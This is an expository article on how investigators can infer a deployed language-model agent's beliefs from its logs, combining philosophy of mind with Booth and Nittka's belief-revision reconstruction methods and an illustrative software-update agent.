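# Reconstructing what a deployed AI model believes from its logged interactions

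## What a log contains and what it means for a model to believe something

Reconstructing an AI model's beliefs means using a stored record of what the model received and produced to infer what it took to be true at a particular moment. People usually need to do this after something has gone wrong. Companies run large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next, as assistants and increasingly as agents that search files, run code and install software. If such an agent deletes a database, for example, its operators want to know whether it believed there was a backup.

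This problem predates language models. In 1973, the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter who knows only a stranger's behaviour could work out the stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings, as Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2008, Booth and Nittka formulated a version of the question in logic in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*. They asked how to infer the rest of what an agent believed from the messages it received and a partial list of what it did and did not believe after each one. The operator of a language model often has a verbatim record, which neither Davidson nor the logicians could count on.

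### What the record holds

A fairly complete log of an agent begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before any conversation. It then records the users' messages, the documents that a search tool fetched, and the tool calls (commands that the model writes and another program carries out) with their results. It may also include memory notes, which the agent saved for later runs, and a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before or between its answers and actions. Technical fields record the model version, the timestamps, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word. A transcript is the part of a log that covers one run or conversation.

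Few logs have all of this. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning. A search tool may record only the address of a page that has since changed, and logging software may cut off long tool results. When a conversation outgrows the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the agent's software may drop or summarise the older part without marking where it did so. The version field may hold only a product name, and the provider may have since changed the weights used under that name.

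A software agent installs updates on a company's servers. Its log contains three messages: "this release passed review", "if it passed review, it is safe to install", and "it is not safe to install". A fault has wiped the timestamps, and the order of the messages in the file doesn't show the order in which they were written. Any two of the messages could be true together, but not all three. Someone wants to know whether the agent thought the release was safe.

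In one respect this agent is easier to study than a person. Between calls, a language model keeps nothing except its weights, the numbers that training fixed. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, list this statelessness among the properties that agents inherit from the models inside them. What looks like memory in a chat is the surrounding software supplying the conversation again with each new message, and what looks like memory over weeks is a saved note that the software pastes back in. So if $W$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the complete text in the context window, the activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes the text, are a function of the two:

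$$h = f(W, c)$$

The weights together with one particular text make an instance, and $h$ is the state that the instance is in.

The model's internal state is far larger than the text. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes and stores vectors that it can use when processing later tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calculates that when Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's largest, makes its next prediction at the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. An ordinary log contains none of this, but investigators can rebuild it by running the whole text through the same weights, a practice known as replay. Providers normally do the same when they move a conversation to another server, and the result differs from the original only by small rounding errors.

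The sampling settings hardly matter here, because they affect the random choice of each word and the transcript already contains the words the system picked. They do matter for judging how typical an answer was, or what else the model might easily have written.

Reconstruction is hard when $W$ or part of $c$ is missing. Running an old transcript through a newer model shows how the newer model interprets the text, which may differ from how the old one did. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a replacement model cannot use its predecessor's stored vectors and has to build its own from the transcript. For the update agent, the missing part of $c$ is the order of three messages. Even if the log is otherwise complete, the six possible orders give six candidate texts and possibly six different states.

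### Belief, degree of belief and commitment

Recovering the state would yield a long list of activations, from which an investigator would still have to work out the model's beliefs. A belief is a state in which the system treats a claim as true, and it shows in how the system answers, reasons and acts. Chalmers classes belief among the propositional attitudes, which are stances towards a claim, and warns against confusing the stance with the claim. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, have one as a goal, or merely be supposing one. The update agent's second message calls for supposing. An agent working through "if it passed review" may write "so it passed, and therefore..." in its reasoning without believing that the release passed review.

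Chalmers also separates beliefs that are active at a given time, which in a neural network would be found in the activations, from beliefs that are only available, which would be stored in the weights. A model may be ready to answer that Paris is the capital of France even if France never comes up in its log.

Belief also comes in degrees. A system's degree of belief in a claim is how probable it treats the claim as being, from 0 to 1, so someone with a degree of belief of 0.25 in rain today gives it a one in four chance. For the update agent, the degree may matter more than a yes or no. If its degree of belief that a release is safe is 0.6, it could sensibly install the release on a test machine but not on the payroll server. Nobody observes this number directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats it as a latent variable, which an observer infers from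 its effects on several outputs.

A commitment is a claim or promise that the system has put on record and that others can hold it to, whether or not the system believes it. Suppose the update agent wrote, "I will not install this until a person confirms." The log shows that it wrote this, but not whether it thought the release was dangerous, because its system prompt may have told it to send that line about every release. An agent can also act on a belief for a whole run without ever stating it.

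Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, the agent's sentence expresses no commitment. The practical notion of commitment still seems largely usable, because the people who read the sentence took it in its ordinary sense and can hold the agent's operator to it in that sense. The argument more seriously weakens the inference from the sentence to a mind that meant it, but that inference already needed separate support.

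### Behaviour or inner representation

For interpretationists, whether the agent really believes that the release is safe depends on how well attributing that belief predicts its actions. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's formulation, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. People attribute beliefs to one another in much this way, without looking inside anyone's head, and Beckmann and Butlin observe that doing the same with language models is remarkably useful for explaining and predicting what they do. Someone who has only a log can also test such an attribution, since a belief attributed from half the transcript should predict what happens in the other half.

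The usual objection to the interpretationist's definition of belief is that too many systems meet it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids this objection by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes a claim if its behaviour is interpretable as believing it. This matches the interpretationist's definition word for word, but Chalmers offers it as a stipulation and not as a theory of belief. He concedes that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has some. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) argues that they are too easy to have to be of much use. A model's quasi-beliefs flip as soon as it is told to play a villain, which to him looks more like prediction tied to a context than like a psychological state.

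That is a serious worry for anyone asking whether models have minds. It matters less to an investigator, who is asking what the system treated as true in a particular context, because a good log contains that context. Still, a belief inferred from one transcript may not carry over to the next.

Representationalists accept successful prediction as evidence, but they also want an internal state that represents the claim and functions as a belief in the model's processing. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a user who mentions a personal fact that the model brings up much later. Both camps may say that the model formed a belief, but the representationalist would also look for whatever carried the fact from the first mention to the second. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, which Beckmann and Butlin describe, shows that a model can have an internal state that leaves no trace in the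 transcript at the time. Asked for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", Anthropic's model Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and an internal feature representing "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line. This was an intention rather than a belief, but a belief could be missing from the transcript in the same way.

The representational view has drawbacks. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent anything, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) has to survey four families of theory before it can apply the test. It then examines dispositions to act as a second requirement, so behaviour matters on either view. An ordinary log also lacks the activations needed to look for internal representations.

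The disagreement corresponds to a difference in how much evidence is available. Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. David Lewis, replying to him in 1974, allowed all the physical facts about the person. An investigator with only a log is in Davidson's position, and one who also has the weights is somewhat closer to Lewis's. Smolin and Wilder, whose tests are purely behavioural, leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Much practical work can probably leave it open too, until the behavioural and internal evidence conflict.

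### Whose belief

Everything the model says in a log is labelled "the assistant", and it is not obvious what that label refers to. The weights are a good answer for some beliefs, since every instance of a model starts with whatever training instilled. But they are a poor candidate for the holder of all the beliefs expressed in a transcript. They do not change during a conversation, and across conversations they produce behaviour too varied for any coherent set of beliefs to explain. According to Beckmann and Butlin, these are among Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the weights. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a provider may process successive turns of one conversation in different cities, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

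The remaining candidates are about the size of a conversation. Chalmers favours the thread, a chain of instances in which each takes over the conversational history from the one before. A thread continues even if the model changes midway. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation across whatever hardware. It ends when the model changes, because the new model replaces the old internal states with its own. The difference matters in practice because, as Congdon notes, some versions of GPT-5 automatically routed individual messages to different internal models. The thread seems the better unit for commitments, since a promise made at turn three still stands at turn nine, whichever model is answering. The virtual instance is the safer unit for beliefs, because the model at turn nine may never have been in the state that produced turn three.

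Personas complicate this further. A persona is a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant that developers train for. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously two views on which personas determine where one mind ends and another begins. On the first view, a conversation in which the persona changes involves two minds, one after the other. On the second, all the stretches in which the same model runs the same persona belong to a single mind, even across separate conversations.

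Beckmann and Butlin also report a small experiment on how a persona persists. They gave Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model, a conversation that had led it to present itself as conscious. They then shifted the stored vectors at the positions of the model's own earlier replies by about 15% along the direction associated with the assistant character. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". They describe the result as preliminary. If it holds up, a log that kept the users' messages but dropped the model's replies would omit part of what determined which character was answering.

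Treating the persona as a single believer across conversations has an awkward consequence, which Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge. Two users can each tell an instance something credible about recent events, the two accounts can conflict, and the one mind then believes both a claim and its negation. They find this tolerable, on the ground that separate branches with different experiences may hold different beliefs. Investigators had better not pool the branches, though, or they will find contradictions that no instance ever held. (Smolin and Wilder's measurements suggest that instances can drift apart even from the same starting text, once they have reasoned separately.)

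*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw this boundary, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) relays a list of six: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the scaffolded system, which is the model together with the software around it. The scaffolded system matters for agents with memory notes, because a claim can stay in a file for weeks while no instance is running. *The persona selection model*, an account from Anthropic of how assistants get their character, leaves open whether understanding the assistant persona would tell us everything we want to know about the system. The instance is still the sensible default for reading a log, because the weights and context together determine it.

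### Before, during and after

An investigator can ask what the agent believed just before the first recorded message, what it believed after some later message (beyond what the record already states), or what it will believe after one more message. Booth and Nittka treat these as separate questions.

A newly started instance's initial beliefs depend on its weights and system prompt. If the log starts partway through a run, the model's beliefs at that point also depend on earlier text that wasn't saved.

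To infer what a model believed partway through a log, we need to know which text was in its context window at that step. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish between items that each occur somewhere in a stretch of an agent's activity and items that are present together at a single step. For example, a log may contain a warning at turn two and an installation at turn ninety, but the software may have removed the warning from the context window at turn sixty. An agent can also receive a message without believing it. In *A Method for Reasoning about other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, Nittka and Booth note that the observer may have to infer which messages the agent accepted.

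To make predictions, an investigator needs to know both an agent's current beliefs and whatever determines how new information will change them. Together these make up the agent's epistemic state. For example, two agents may both believe that a release is safe, one because the release passed review and the other because it trusts the vendor absolutely. If both learn that the reviewers skipped half the tests, the first may change its mind while the second does not.

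The update agent may have trusted the review process before anyone wrote to it, or it may have had no view. It may have made its decision before or after the warning arrived. The three messages cannot all be true, so if the agent had received all of them and its beliefs were consistent, it must have rejected at least one. If "it is not safe to install" came last, the agent most likely believed it. If it came first, the two later messages may have changed the agent's mind. Because the timestamps are gone, the investigator has to work out what the agent would have believed under each of the six possible orders and see whether any answer holds in all of them.

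## Logical methods for working back from a record to beliefs

Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that may contradict them. Most researchers in this field start from the agent's present beliefs and a new message, and work out what it should believe next. Booth and Nittka work backwards from an observer's partial record of the agent's responses to messages. They assume that the agent handles messages by a particular rule, and they look for an initial state from which that rule would have produced the recorded responses. Running the rule forward from that state then fills in beliefs that the record leaves out.

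Booth and Nittka's *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations* (2005) presents the first version, motivated partly by the law, where guilt can depend on who knew what at what time. That version used only reports of what the agent believed. An agent that believed everything, including contradictions, would fit any such record, so the 2008 version rules that agent out and also uses reports of what the agent did not believe. These are easy to find in a dialogue. If the update agent answers a message by sincerely asking whether the release is safe, it believes neither that the release is safe nor that it isn't.

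### The record and the assumed agent

Booth and Nittka write a record as an observation, which is a list of triples, one for each message:

$$o = \langle(\varphi_1,\theta_1,D_1),\dots,(\varphi_n,\theta_n,D_n)\rangle$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the $i$-th message, $\theta_i$ is something the agent believed after receiving it, and $D_i$ is a set of sentences it did not believe at that point. The agent may have believed much more than $\theta_i$. If the record has nothing about its beliefs at some step, $\theta_i$ is $\top$, a sentence that is always true, and $D_i$ is empty.

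The agent's epistemic state is a pair $[\rho,\kappa]$. The sequence $\rho$ holds the messages it has received so far, oldest first, and $\kappa$ is its core belief, which no message can dislodge. When a new message arrives, the agent adds it to the end of $\rho$. To work out what it believes, it starts from $\kappa$ and goes back through $\rho$ from the newest message to the oldest. It adds each sentence that is consistent with what it has collected so far and skips the others. The function $f$ does this for any sequence whose last member is $\alpha_1$:

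$$f(\alpha_m,\dots,\alpha_1)=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 & \text{if } m=1\\ \alpha_m\wedge f(\alpha_{m-1},\dots,\alpha_1) & \text{if this is consistent}\\ f(\alpha_{m-1},\dots,\alpha_1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent believes $f(\rho\cdot\kappa)$, where $\rho\cdot\kappa$ is $\rho$ with $\kappa$ added at the end, and everything that logically follows from it. When a sentence would cause a contradiction, the agent skips it and continues with the rest, so it may believe an old message but not a newer one. A message that contradicts the core stays in $\rho$, but the agent never believes it.

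A state explains an observation if its core is consistent and if, after each message, $f$ yields $\theta_i$ and none of the sentences in $D_i$. Booth and Nittka's Example 2.5 shows what this involves. Let $p$ stand for "this release passed review", $q$ for "it is safe" and $r$ for "the vendor signed it" (their letters have no particular meaning). The observation is

$$\langle(p,q,\varnothing),(q,r,\varnothing)\rangle$$

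so the agent heard that the release had passed review and then believed it was safe, and after hearing that it was safe it believed that the vendor had signed it. The state $[(p\to q),\,r]$ explains this. After the first message the agent collects $r$, then $p$, then $p\to q$, which together imply $q$. After the second it collects $r$, $q$, $p$ and $p\to q$, and $r$ is among its beliefs as required. If the core is $\top$ instead of $r$, the explanation fails, because the agent ends up with $p\wedge q$ and no view on the signature. The state $[(p\to q),\top]$ also fails to explain $\langle(p,\top,\{q\})\rangle$, in which the agent hears $p$ and does not believe $q$, because $f$ gives it $p\wedge q$.

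Nittka and Booth list several other states that explain the two-message observation. One is $[(q\wedge r),\neg p]$, which describes an agent that was sure all along that the release had not passed review, ignored the contrary message, and believed the release was safe for some other reason. Any observation that can be explained has infinitely many explanations, so the method needs a way to choose among them.

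### Choosing an initial state

Booth and Nittka's choice relies on the fact that, under $f$, a series of messages has the same effect on the agent's beliefs as a single message that combines them. For a given core, the combined message is $f(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i,\kappa)$. Each entry in the record therefore becomes a fact about the agent's initial state: if the agent had received this combined message at the start, it would have believed $\theta_i$ and nothing in $D_i$. Booth and Nittka call such facts conditional beliefs and write them $\lambda\Rightarrow\chi$, meaning that the agent would believe $\chi$ on learning $\lambda$.

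The record supplies only a few of the agent's conditional beliefs. The method fills in the rest with rational closure, a construction by Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor that assumes every situation is as normal as the known conditionals allow. The first round reads all the conditionals as plain if-then statements. If these statements together imply that the "if" part of a conditional is false, that conditional is exceptional and is set aside for the next round, which repeats the test on the exceptional conditionals alone. Sorting stops when a round sets nothing new aside. The conjunction of each round's if-then statements becomes one sentence of the initial $\rho$. The first round's sentence, which covers all the conditionals, comes last in $\rho$, so the agent consults it before the sentences for the exceptions.

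The construction needs one more rule to handle things the agent did not believe. If the statements in a round would lead the agent, on learning $\lambda$, to believe something it did not in fact believe, the construction adds $\neg\lambda$ to that round. The general statements then no longer apply when $\lambda$ is true.

Suppose that the update agent hears that the release passed review and then believes it safe. It next hears $t$, "the reviewers skipped half the tests", and then believes that the release is not safe. (This case is an illustration and does not come from the papers.) With no core belief, the record gives the conditionals $p\Rightarrow q$ and $p\wedge t\Rightarrow\neg q$. As plain if-then statements they imply that $p$ and $t$ cannot both be true, because the release would then be both safe and unsafe. So $p\wedge t\Rightarrow\neg q$ is exceptional and goes into a second round,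 where nothing contradicts it. Leaving out a tautology, the reconstructed initial sequence is

$$\rho=(p\wedge t\to\neg q,\;\; p\to(q\wedge\neg t))$$

The agent thus initially believed that if the release passed review, it was safe and the reviewers had not skipped half the tests. After the first message, it believed $p$, $q$ and $\neg t$. After the second, it kept $t$ and $p$, had to skip this general belief, and added the exception, from which it concluded that the release was unsafe.

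No entry in the record mentions $\neg t$ as a belief, but every agent of the assumed kind must have held it. When a message is compatible with such an agent's beliefs, the agent adds it and gives nothing up. The agent stopped believing $q$ on hearing $t$, so $t$ must have contradicted something it already believed. This inference assumes that belief is all or nothing. An agent that was 80% sure of $q$ could become less sure on hearing about the skipped tests without ever having had an opinion about them.

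To choose the core, Booth and Nittka's algorithm starts with none ($\kappa=\top$) and carries out the sorting. If the last round leaves a sentence that is not a tautology, no initial sequence can explain the record with that core, so the algorithm adds the leftover sentence to the core and starts again. For the observation $\langle(p,\neg p,\varnothing)\rangle$, in which an agent hears that a release passed review and then believes that it did not, the first pass leaves $\neg p$. The second pass succeeds with $\neg p$ as the core, so the agent must have been unshakeably convinced from the start that the release did not pass.

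The algorithm returns the logically weakest core that works, and every other workable core implies it. If the observer uses this core to predict that the agent will reject some message, the real agent will reject it too, provided it follows the assumed rule. Further observations from before or after the recorded period cannot overturn this prediction. The initial sequence is also cautious, since among all sequences that work with the same core, it ascribes the fewest beliefs to the agent at the earliest point where they differ.

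Belief extrapolation, a related method by Florence Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Jérôme Lang, assumes that things stay the same unless the evidence forces a change. Given reports of $p$, then $q$, then $r$, it implies that all three were true throughout. Booth and Nittka, by contrast, conclude only that the agent believed each one after hearing it. Their method seems the better default for an investigator asking whether an agent knew of a danger before anyone warned it.

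In their simplest example, the observation is $\langle(p,q,\varnothing)\rangle$, meaning that the agent heard that the release had passed review ($p$) and then believed that it was safe ($q$). The reconstruction gives the agent the initial belief $p\to q$ and no core. If the agent now hears that the release is not both reviewed and safe, $\neg(p\wedge q)$, the reconstruction predicts that it will keep $p$, which it was just told, and give up $q$. If it hears $\neg p$ instead, the prediction is that it will believe $\neg p$ and have no view on safety, because it no longer has a reason to believe $q$.

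The algorithm can be slow. Booth and Nittka describe a record in which the agent receives $n+1$ unrelated messages and afterwards believes that all of them were false. On that record, the number of cores the algorithm tries grows exponentially with $n$.

### Records that no state explains

Some records have no explanation, and the reasons vary. In $\langle(p,\top,\{p,\neg p\})\rangle$, for example, the agent hears $p$ and afterwards believes neither $p$ nor $\neg p$. An agent of the assumed kind cannot suspend judgement like this, because it believes $p$ if $p$ is consistent with its core, and otherwise its core implies $\neg p$ and it believes $\neg p$.

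In $\langle(p,\neg p,\varnothing),(\neg p,p,\varnothing)\rangle$, the agent believes the opposite of whatever it hears. Its core would have to imply $\neg p$ for it to reject $p$, and $p$ for it to reject $\neg p$, which would make the core inconsistent. Another inexplicable agent hears $p$ twice in a row and believes $\neg q$ the first time but $q$ the second. Repeating a message gives the assumed agent no new information, so its beliefs should not change.

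From this result, an investigator learns that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The agent may handle messages by a different rule, it may have been insincere, or a message may be missing from the log. Booth and Nittka prefer to report that they have no explanation rather than call the agent inconsistent, and that seems right when the log may be incomplete.

### How much of the answer is certain

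Even when an explanation exists, it may be badly wrong. Suppose the update agent hears that a release passed review, then hears that the vendor rushed the release, and believes each message when it arrives. The reconstruction gives the agent no core belief and predicts that it still believes the release passed review. But if the agent's real core belief was that no rushed release passes review, it stopped believing that the release passed review when it heard the second message. This example is shortened from one by Nittka and Booth, in which the explanation fits the record perfectly but most of the predicted beliefs are wrong.

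They therefore separate guesses from what they call safe conclusions, which hold in every state that explains the record. To test whether the agent must have believed a sentence at a certain step, the observer adds it to the sentences the agent did not believe at that step and reruns the algorithm. If the altered record has no explanation, the agent must have believed the sentence. To test whether the agent must have lacked a belief, the observer adds the sentence to $\theta_i$ instead.

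The test is strict. When the agent heard "this release passed review" ($p$) and then believed the release safe ($q$), the natural conclusion that it believed the message is only a guess, because it may have thought the release safe all along and disbelieved the message. Adding $p$ to the things it did not believe gives the record $\langle(p,q,\{p\})\rangle$, which the state $[(q),\neg p]$ explains.

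Fuller reporting would not always help either. Suppose an agent hears $p$, $q$ and $r$ in turn, and the record gives its complete beliefs after each message as $p$, then $p\wedge q$, then $p\wedge q\wedge r$. The agent may have no core belief and be ready to drop $p$ if someone denies it, or $p$ may be its core belief. Nittka and Booth conclude that even under their strict assumptions, an observer can hardly ever be certain of anything not already in the record. But an observer can often be certain that the agent would reject particular messages, because every workable core implies the weakest workable core.

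### Missing and unreadable messages

The method as described so far needs a complete list of the messages, because a single missing message can change which beliefs it infers. For example, an agent hears $p$ and believes it, then hears $r$ and believes $\neg p$. If it received nothing in between, it must have had the core belief that $r$ rules out $p$. But if it received and believed $\neg p$ in between, that message explains its final belief, and the core belief no longer follows.

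Nittka's *Reasoning About an Agent Based on Its Revision History with Missing Inputs* (2006) does not require a complete record and examines what an observer can still conclude about the core. The 2008 chapter with Booth distinguishes two kinds of gap, both of which occur in agents' logs. The logging software may have cut off a tool result, so that the investigator knows a message arrived but not what it contained, or it may have lost whole turns without leaving a sign.

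For unreadable content, Nittka and Booth put a placeholder in the record and then replace it with a new variable, a letter that appears nowhere else. They prove that if any possible content would make the record explicable, the new variable will too. A placeholder becomes informative when it occurs more than once. Suppose the update agent heard that the release passed review and wrote down a belief that the log preserves only as an unreadable string. After it heard that the release was safe, it no longer held that belief. Whatever the string meant, the agent must have believed before the second message that the release was not safe, since otherwise it would have added the new message and given nothing up.

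A lost message is a placeholder for an input whose content is unknown and to which the record shows no response. Adding one can explain a record that otherwise has no explanation. Suppose an agent receives $p$ ("it passed review") twice, and believes $q$ ("it is safe") after the first time but $\neg q$ after the second. If it received "if it passed review, it is not safe" in between, then an initial belief in $p\to q$ and no core are enough to explain the whole record.

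The trouble is that the observer may not know how many messages are missing. Nittka and Booth treat three situations:

- If any number could be missing anywhere, one placeholder between each pair of neighbouring messages is enough, because it can stand for everything lost there.
- If the observer knows where the gaps are but not how large they are, they argue that each gap needs at most as many placeholders as there are recorded messages after it.
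- If the observer knows the largest number of messages that could be missing but not their places, the method tries every placement and keeps only what all of them imply about the core.

An observer who is unsure how many messages are missing from the log should assume the largest possible number. Assuming an extra message can only weaken the inferred core, but assuming too few may make an agent look stubborn when it had received an unlogged message.

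*Can we forget how we learned? (2024)* studies whether leaving out a message would have made any difference under lexicographic revision, a rule closely related to $f$. Comparing the effects of two sequences of messages is coNP-complete, even when the sequences differ only by one missing message. This makes it as hard as deciding whether one logical formula follows from another. Every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case, but the comparison is trivial for a handful of messages.

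### Lost order

The update agent's log has all three messages but not their order. The messages are $p$ ("this release passed review"), $p\to q$ ("if it passed review, it is safe") and $\neg q$ ("it is not safe"). Booth and Nittka assume the order is known, but one can still run their function on every possible order and see what the results have in common. The following illustration assumes that the agent has no core belief.

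| Order, oldest first | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|
| $\neg q,\; p,\; p\to q$ | passed review, safe |
| $\neg q,\; p\to q,\; p$ | passed review, safe |
| $p\to q,\; p,\; \neg q$ | passed review, not safe |
| $p\to q,\; \neg q,\; p$ | passed review, not safe |
| $p,\; p\to q,\; \neg q$ | not passed, not safe |
| $p,\; \neg q,\; p\to q$ | not passed, not safe |

In every order the agent drops the oldest message, because the two newer ones are consistent with each other and together contradict it. The six orders therefore give three sets of beliefs, each from two orders. The only belief common to all three is that if the release is safe, it passed review ($q\to p$). This is the converse of one of the messages, and nobody sent it to the agent.

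Even a little information about the order helps. If the investigator knows that "it is not safe" came last, the agent certainly believed that the release was not safe, but it may or may not have believed that the release had passed review. Sometimes investigators can rebuild the timestamps, as in the Hugging Face investigation of 2026. The table does not give probabilities. Each set of beliefs comes from two of the six orders, but its probability is one third only if all six orders are equally likely, which is seldom true in a conversation.

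Evidence about belief can also help recover the order of the messages. If the agent sincerely reported after all three messages that the release was safe, then "it is not safe" must have come first.

What the agent believed before the three messages arrived makes no difference to these results unless it was part of the core. The calculation considers older opinions last, and in all six orders the messages have already settled both $p$ and $q$ by then. If the agent trusted the review absolutely, so that $\kappa=p$, it believed $p$ in every order, and its belief about the release's safety depended only on which of the other two messages was newer. If its core belief was that the release was safe, it rejected the warning whenever it came, so its final report would be no evidence about the order.

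### Other rules for changing beliefs

All of this depends on the assumed rule. Liberatore (2015), in *Revision by History*, asks the same kind of question about four rules from the literature. His record is fuller than Booth and Nittka's because it contains the agent's complete beliefs $K_0, K_1,\dots,K_n$ before and after each message $P_1,\dots,P_n$. In his motivating example, a student has to automate database updates that the maintainers have always made by hand. The maintainers cannot explain how they decide between conflicting entries, but the logs contain every new piece of information and what the maintainers did with it, so she can try to infer their priorities.

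In Liberatore's setting, an agent ranks all possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. A message changes the ranking, and the four rules differ in how much they change it. For each rule, he finds a condition that a record meets if and only if some initial ranking could have produced that record. Under all four rules, the agent must believe each message when it receives it, so no core belief can block a message.

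| Rule | What a message does to the ranking | What the record must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The most plausible situations that fit the message move to the top. Nothing else changes. | If any earlier belief set is consistent with the message, the new beliefs are exactly the latest such set plus the message. |
| Restrained | The same, but within each level, situations that fit the message also move ahead of those that do not. | The new beliefs are the latest consistent belief set plus the message, plus the messages since then, added oldest first where consistent. If no earlier set is consistent with the message, the new beliefs settle whether each earlier message is true. |
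| Lexicographic | Every situation that fits the message moves ahead of every situation that does not. | The new beliefs imply what one gets by collecting messages backwards from the newest, as $f$ does, and the plausibility comparisons that the record implies never run in a circle. |
| Reinforcement | Situations that fit the message move up together until the best reach the top. The others move down one level. | There is a set of shifts, one per message, that puts each situation the agent ever thought possible at the top exactly when its beliefs allowed it. |

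Booth and Nittka's rule is lexicographic revision with a core belief added. Checking the condition is coNP-complete for natural, restrained and lexicographic revision. For reinforcement revision, Liberatore proves this only for records of a fixed length. For longer records, he shows only an upper bound, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. He found these results surprisingly good. Searching through all rankings would be infeasible, since the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of basic facts, and the number of rankings grows exponentially with the number of situations.

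Some records fit all four revision rules, but others show that an agent did not follow a particular rule. In one of Liberatore's examples, adapted here to the update agent, the agent believes that a release is stable. It then learns that the release passed review and that the vendor signed it, and believes both. Finally, it hears that the release isn't stable, and afterwards it believes only that and has no view on the review or the signature. Natural revision can produce this record, but lexicographic and restrained revision cannot, whatever the initial ranking. Under lexicographic revision, the agent would still believe that the release passed review and that the vendor signed it. Under restrained revision, it might disbelieve either, but it would have a definite view on both.

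The choice of rule also changes the answer for the three messages. If the agent starts out with every situation equally plausible and uses natural revision, it drops the middle message in all six orders, whereas $f$ drops the oldest. For example, after receiving $p$, then $p\to q$, then $\neg q$, it believes that the release passed review and is not safe. Under $f$ it believes that the release did not pass. The three possible sets of beliefs are the same as before, so an investigator who has no idea of the order reaches the same cautious conclusion under either rule. An investigator who knows the full order gets a different answer under each rule, and needs evidence about which rule the agent follows.

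An agent may also use different rules at different steps. For example, it might let a user's correction override everything and give a search result much less weight. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions (2021)* deals with sequences in which the rule varies from step to step, and reduces ten operations for changing beliefs to three. We can therefore calculate forward through a mixed sequence, but working backwards is harder if the record does not show which rule the agent used at each step.

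### Do language models fit the assumptions?

This work by Booth, Nittka and Liberatore predates today's language models and doesn't apply the method to any language model. Using it on an agent's log would require translating the log into logical formulas, since Nittka and Booth assume that messages and beliefs are already in that form. It would also require deciding which of the agent's statements to enter as beliefs. The papers assume sincerity, so entering a scripted promise to wait for confirmation as evidence that the agent believed there was danger would make the whole reconstruction unreliable.

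Giving priority to recent messages is doubtful even for people. Nittka and Booth call the equation of recency with reliability highly debatable, and Liberatore cites experiments in which people gave too much weight to what they had learned early. Booth and Meyer, in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2006), trace most schemes for repeated revision to some version of the idea that the newest information is best, but note that these schemes differ in how long a message keeps its priority once newer ones arrive. Deployed models raise a more specific problem, because the system prompt comes first but operators usually mean it to outrank what follows, while the newest item in the context may be a web page of unknown origin. An investigator could put the system prompt's factual claims into the core, but that assumes no later message could persuade the model otherwise.

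A model's weights do not change during a conversation, but this does not guarantee a fixed core of beliefs. As Congdon pointed out in objecting to quasi-beliefs, an instruction to play a villain can reverse much of what a model says it believes. The assumed agent also never loses a message from $\rho$, and an old message can become active again when something newer stops contradicting it. A language model, however, loses whatever the software removes from its context window, so an investigator should apply $f$ only to the text that was in the window at the step in question.

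Logical closure, the assumption that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, is the least realistic of the three. *From Doyle to AGM (2026)*, a survey of belief change, describes logically closed belief sets as an idealisation and contrasts them with belief bases, which contain only the sentences the agent explicitly holds. A belief base seems closer to a context window full of text. Real models also contradict themselves. If an agent in a transcript sincerely affirms both a claim and its negation at the same step, no state with a consistent core can explain the transcript, and the method cannot be used to infer anything further from it.

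Nittka and Booth mention that a single initial state can be made to explain several observations at once, for example when identical copies of a software agent face different situations. This suits language models, because instances with the same weights and system prompt are such copies. Every conditional belief in the method is about the initial state, so conditionals from many transcripts can go into one set, and a core that fits one run may fail on another. The pooling covers only the beliefs the instances started with, not those they formed later in separate conversations. Random word choice is an obstacle, because two copies may respond differently to the same message, and no single state can explain both responses.

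An investigator who still has the weights can also test the assumed rule. For the update agent, the investigator could give fresh instances the three messages in each of the six orders, many times over, and ask whether the release passed review and whether it is safe. If the instances nearly always gave up the oldest message, $f$ would be a reasonable guide to what the original agent believed. If they gave up the middle one, natural revision would fit better. If they always gave up the same message wherever it stood, the investigator could say what the agent probably believed without recovering the lost order.

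## Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs

The logical methods start from reports of what an agent believed. Many logs contain few such reports but plenty of actions, such as running a command, refusing to run another or editing a file. Inferring a belief from an action is harder, because actions depend on both what the agent wants and what it believes. Someone who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain, or may be returning the umbrella to a friend.

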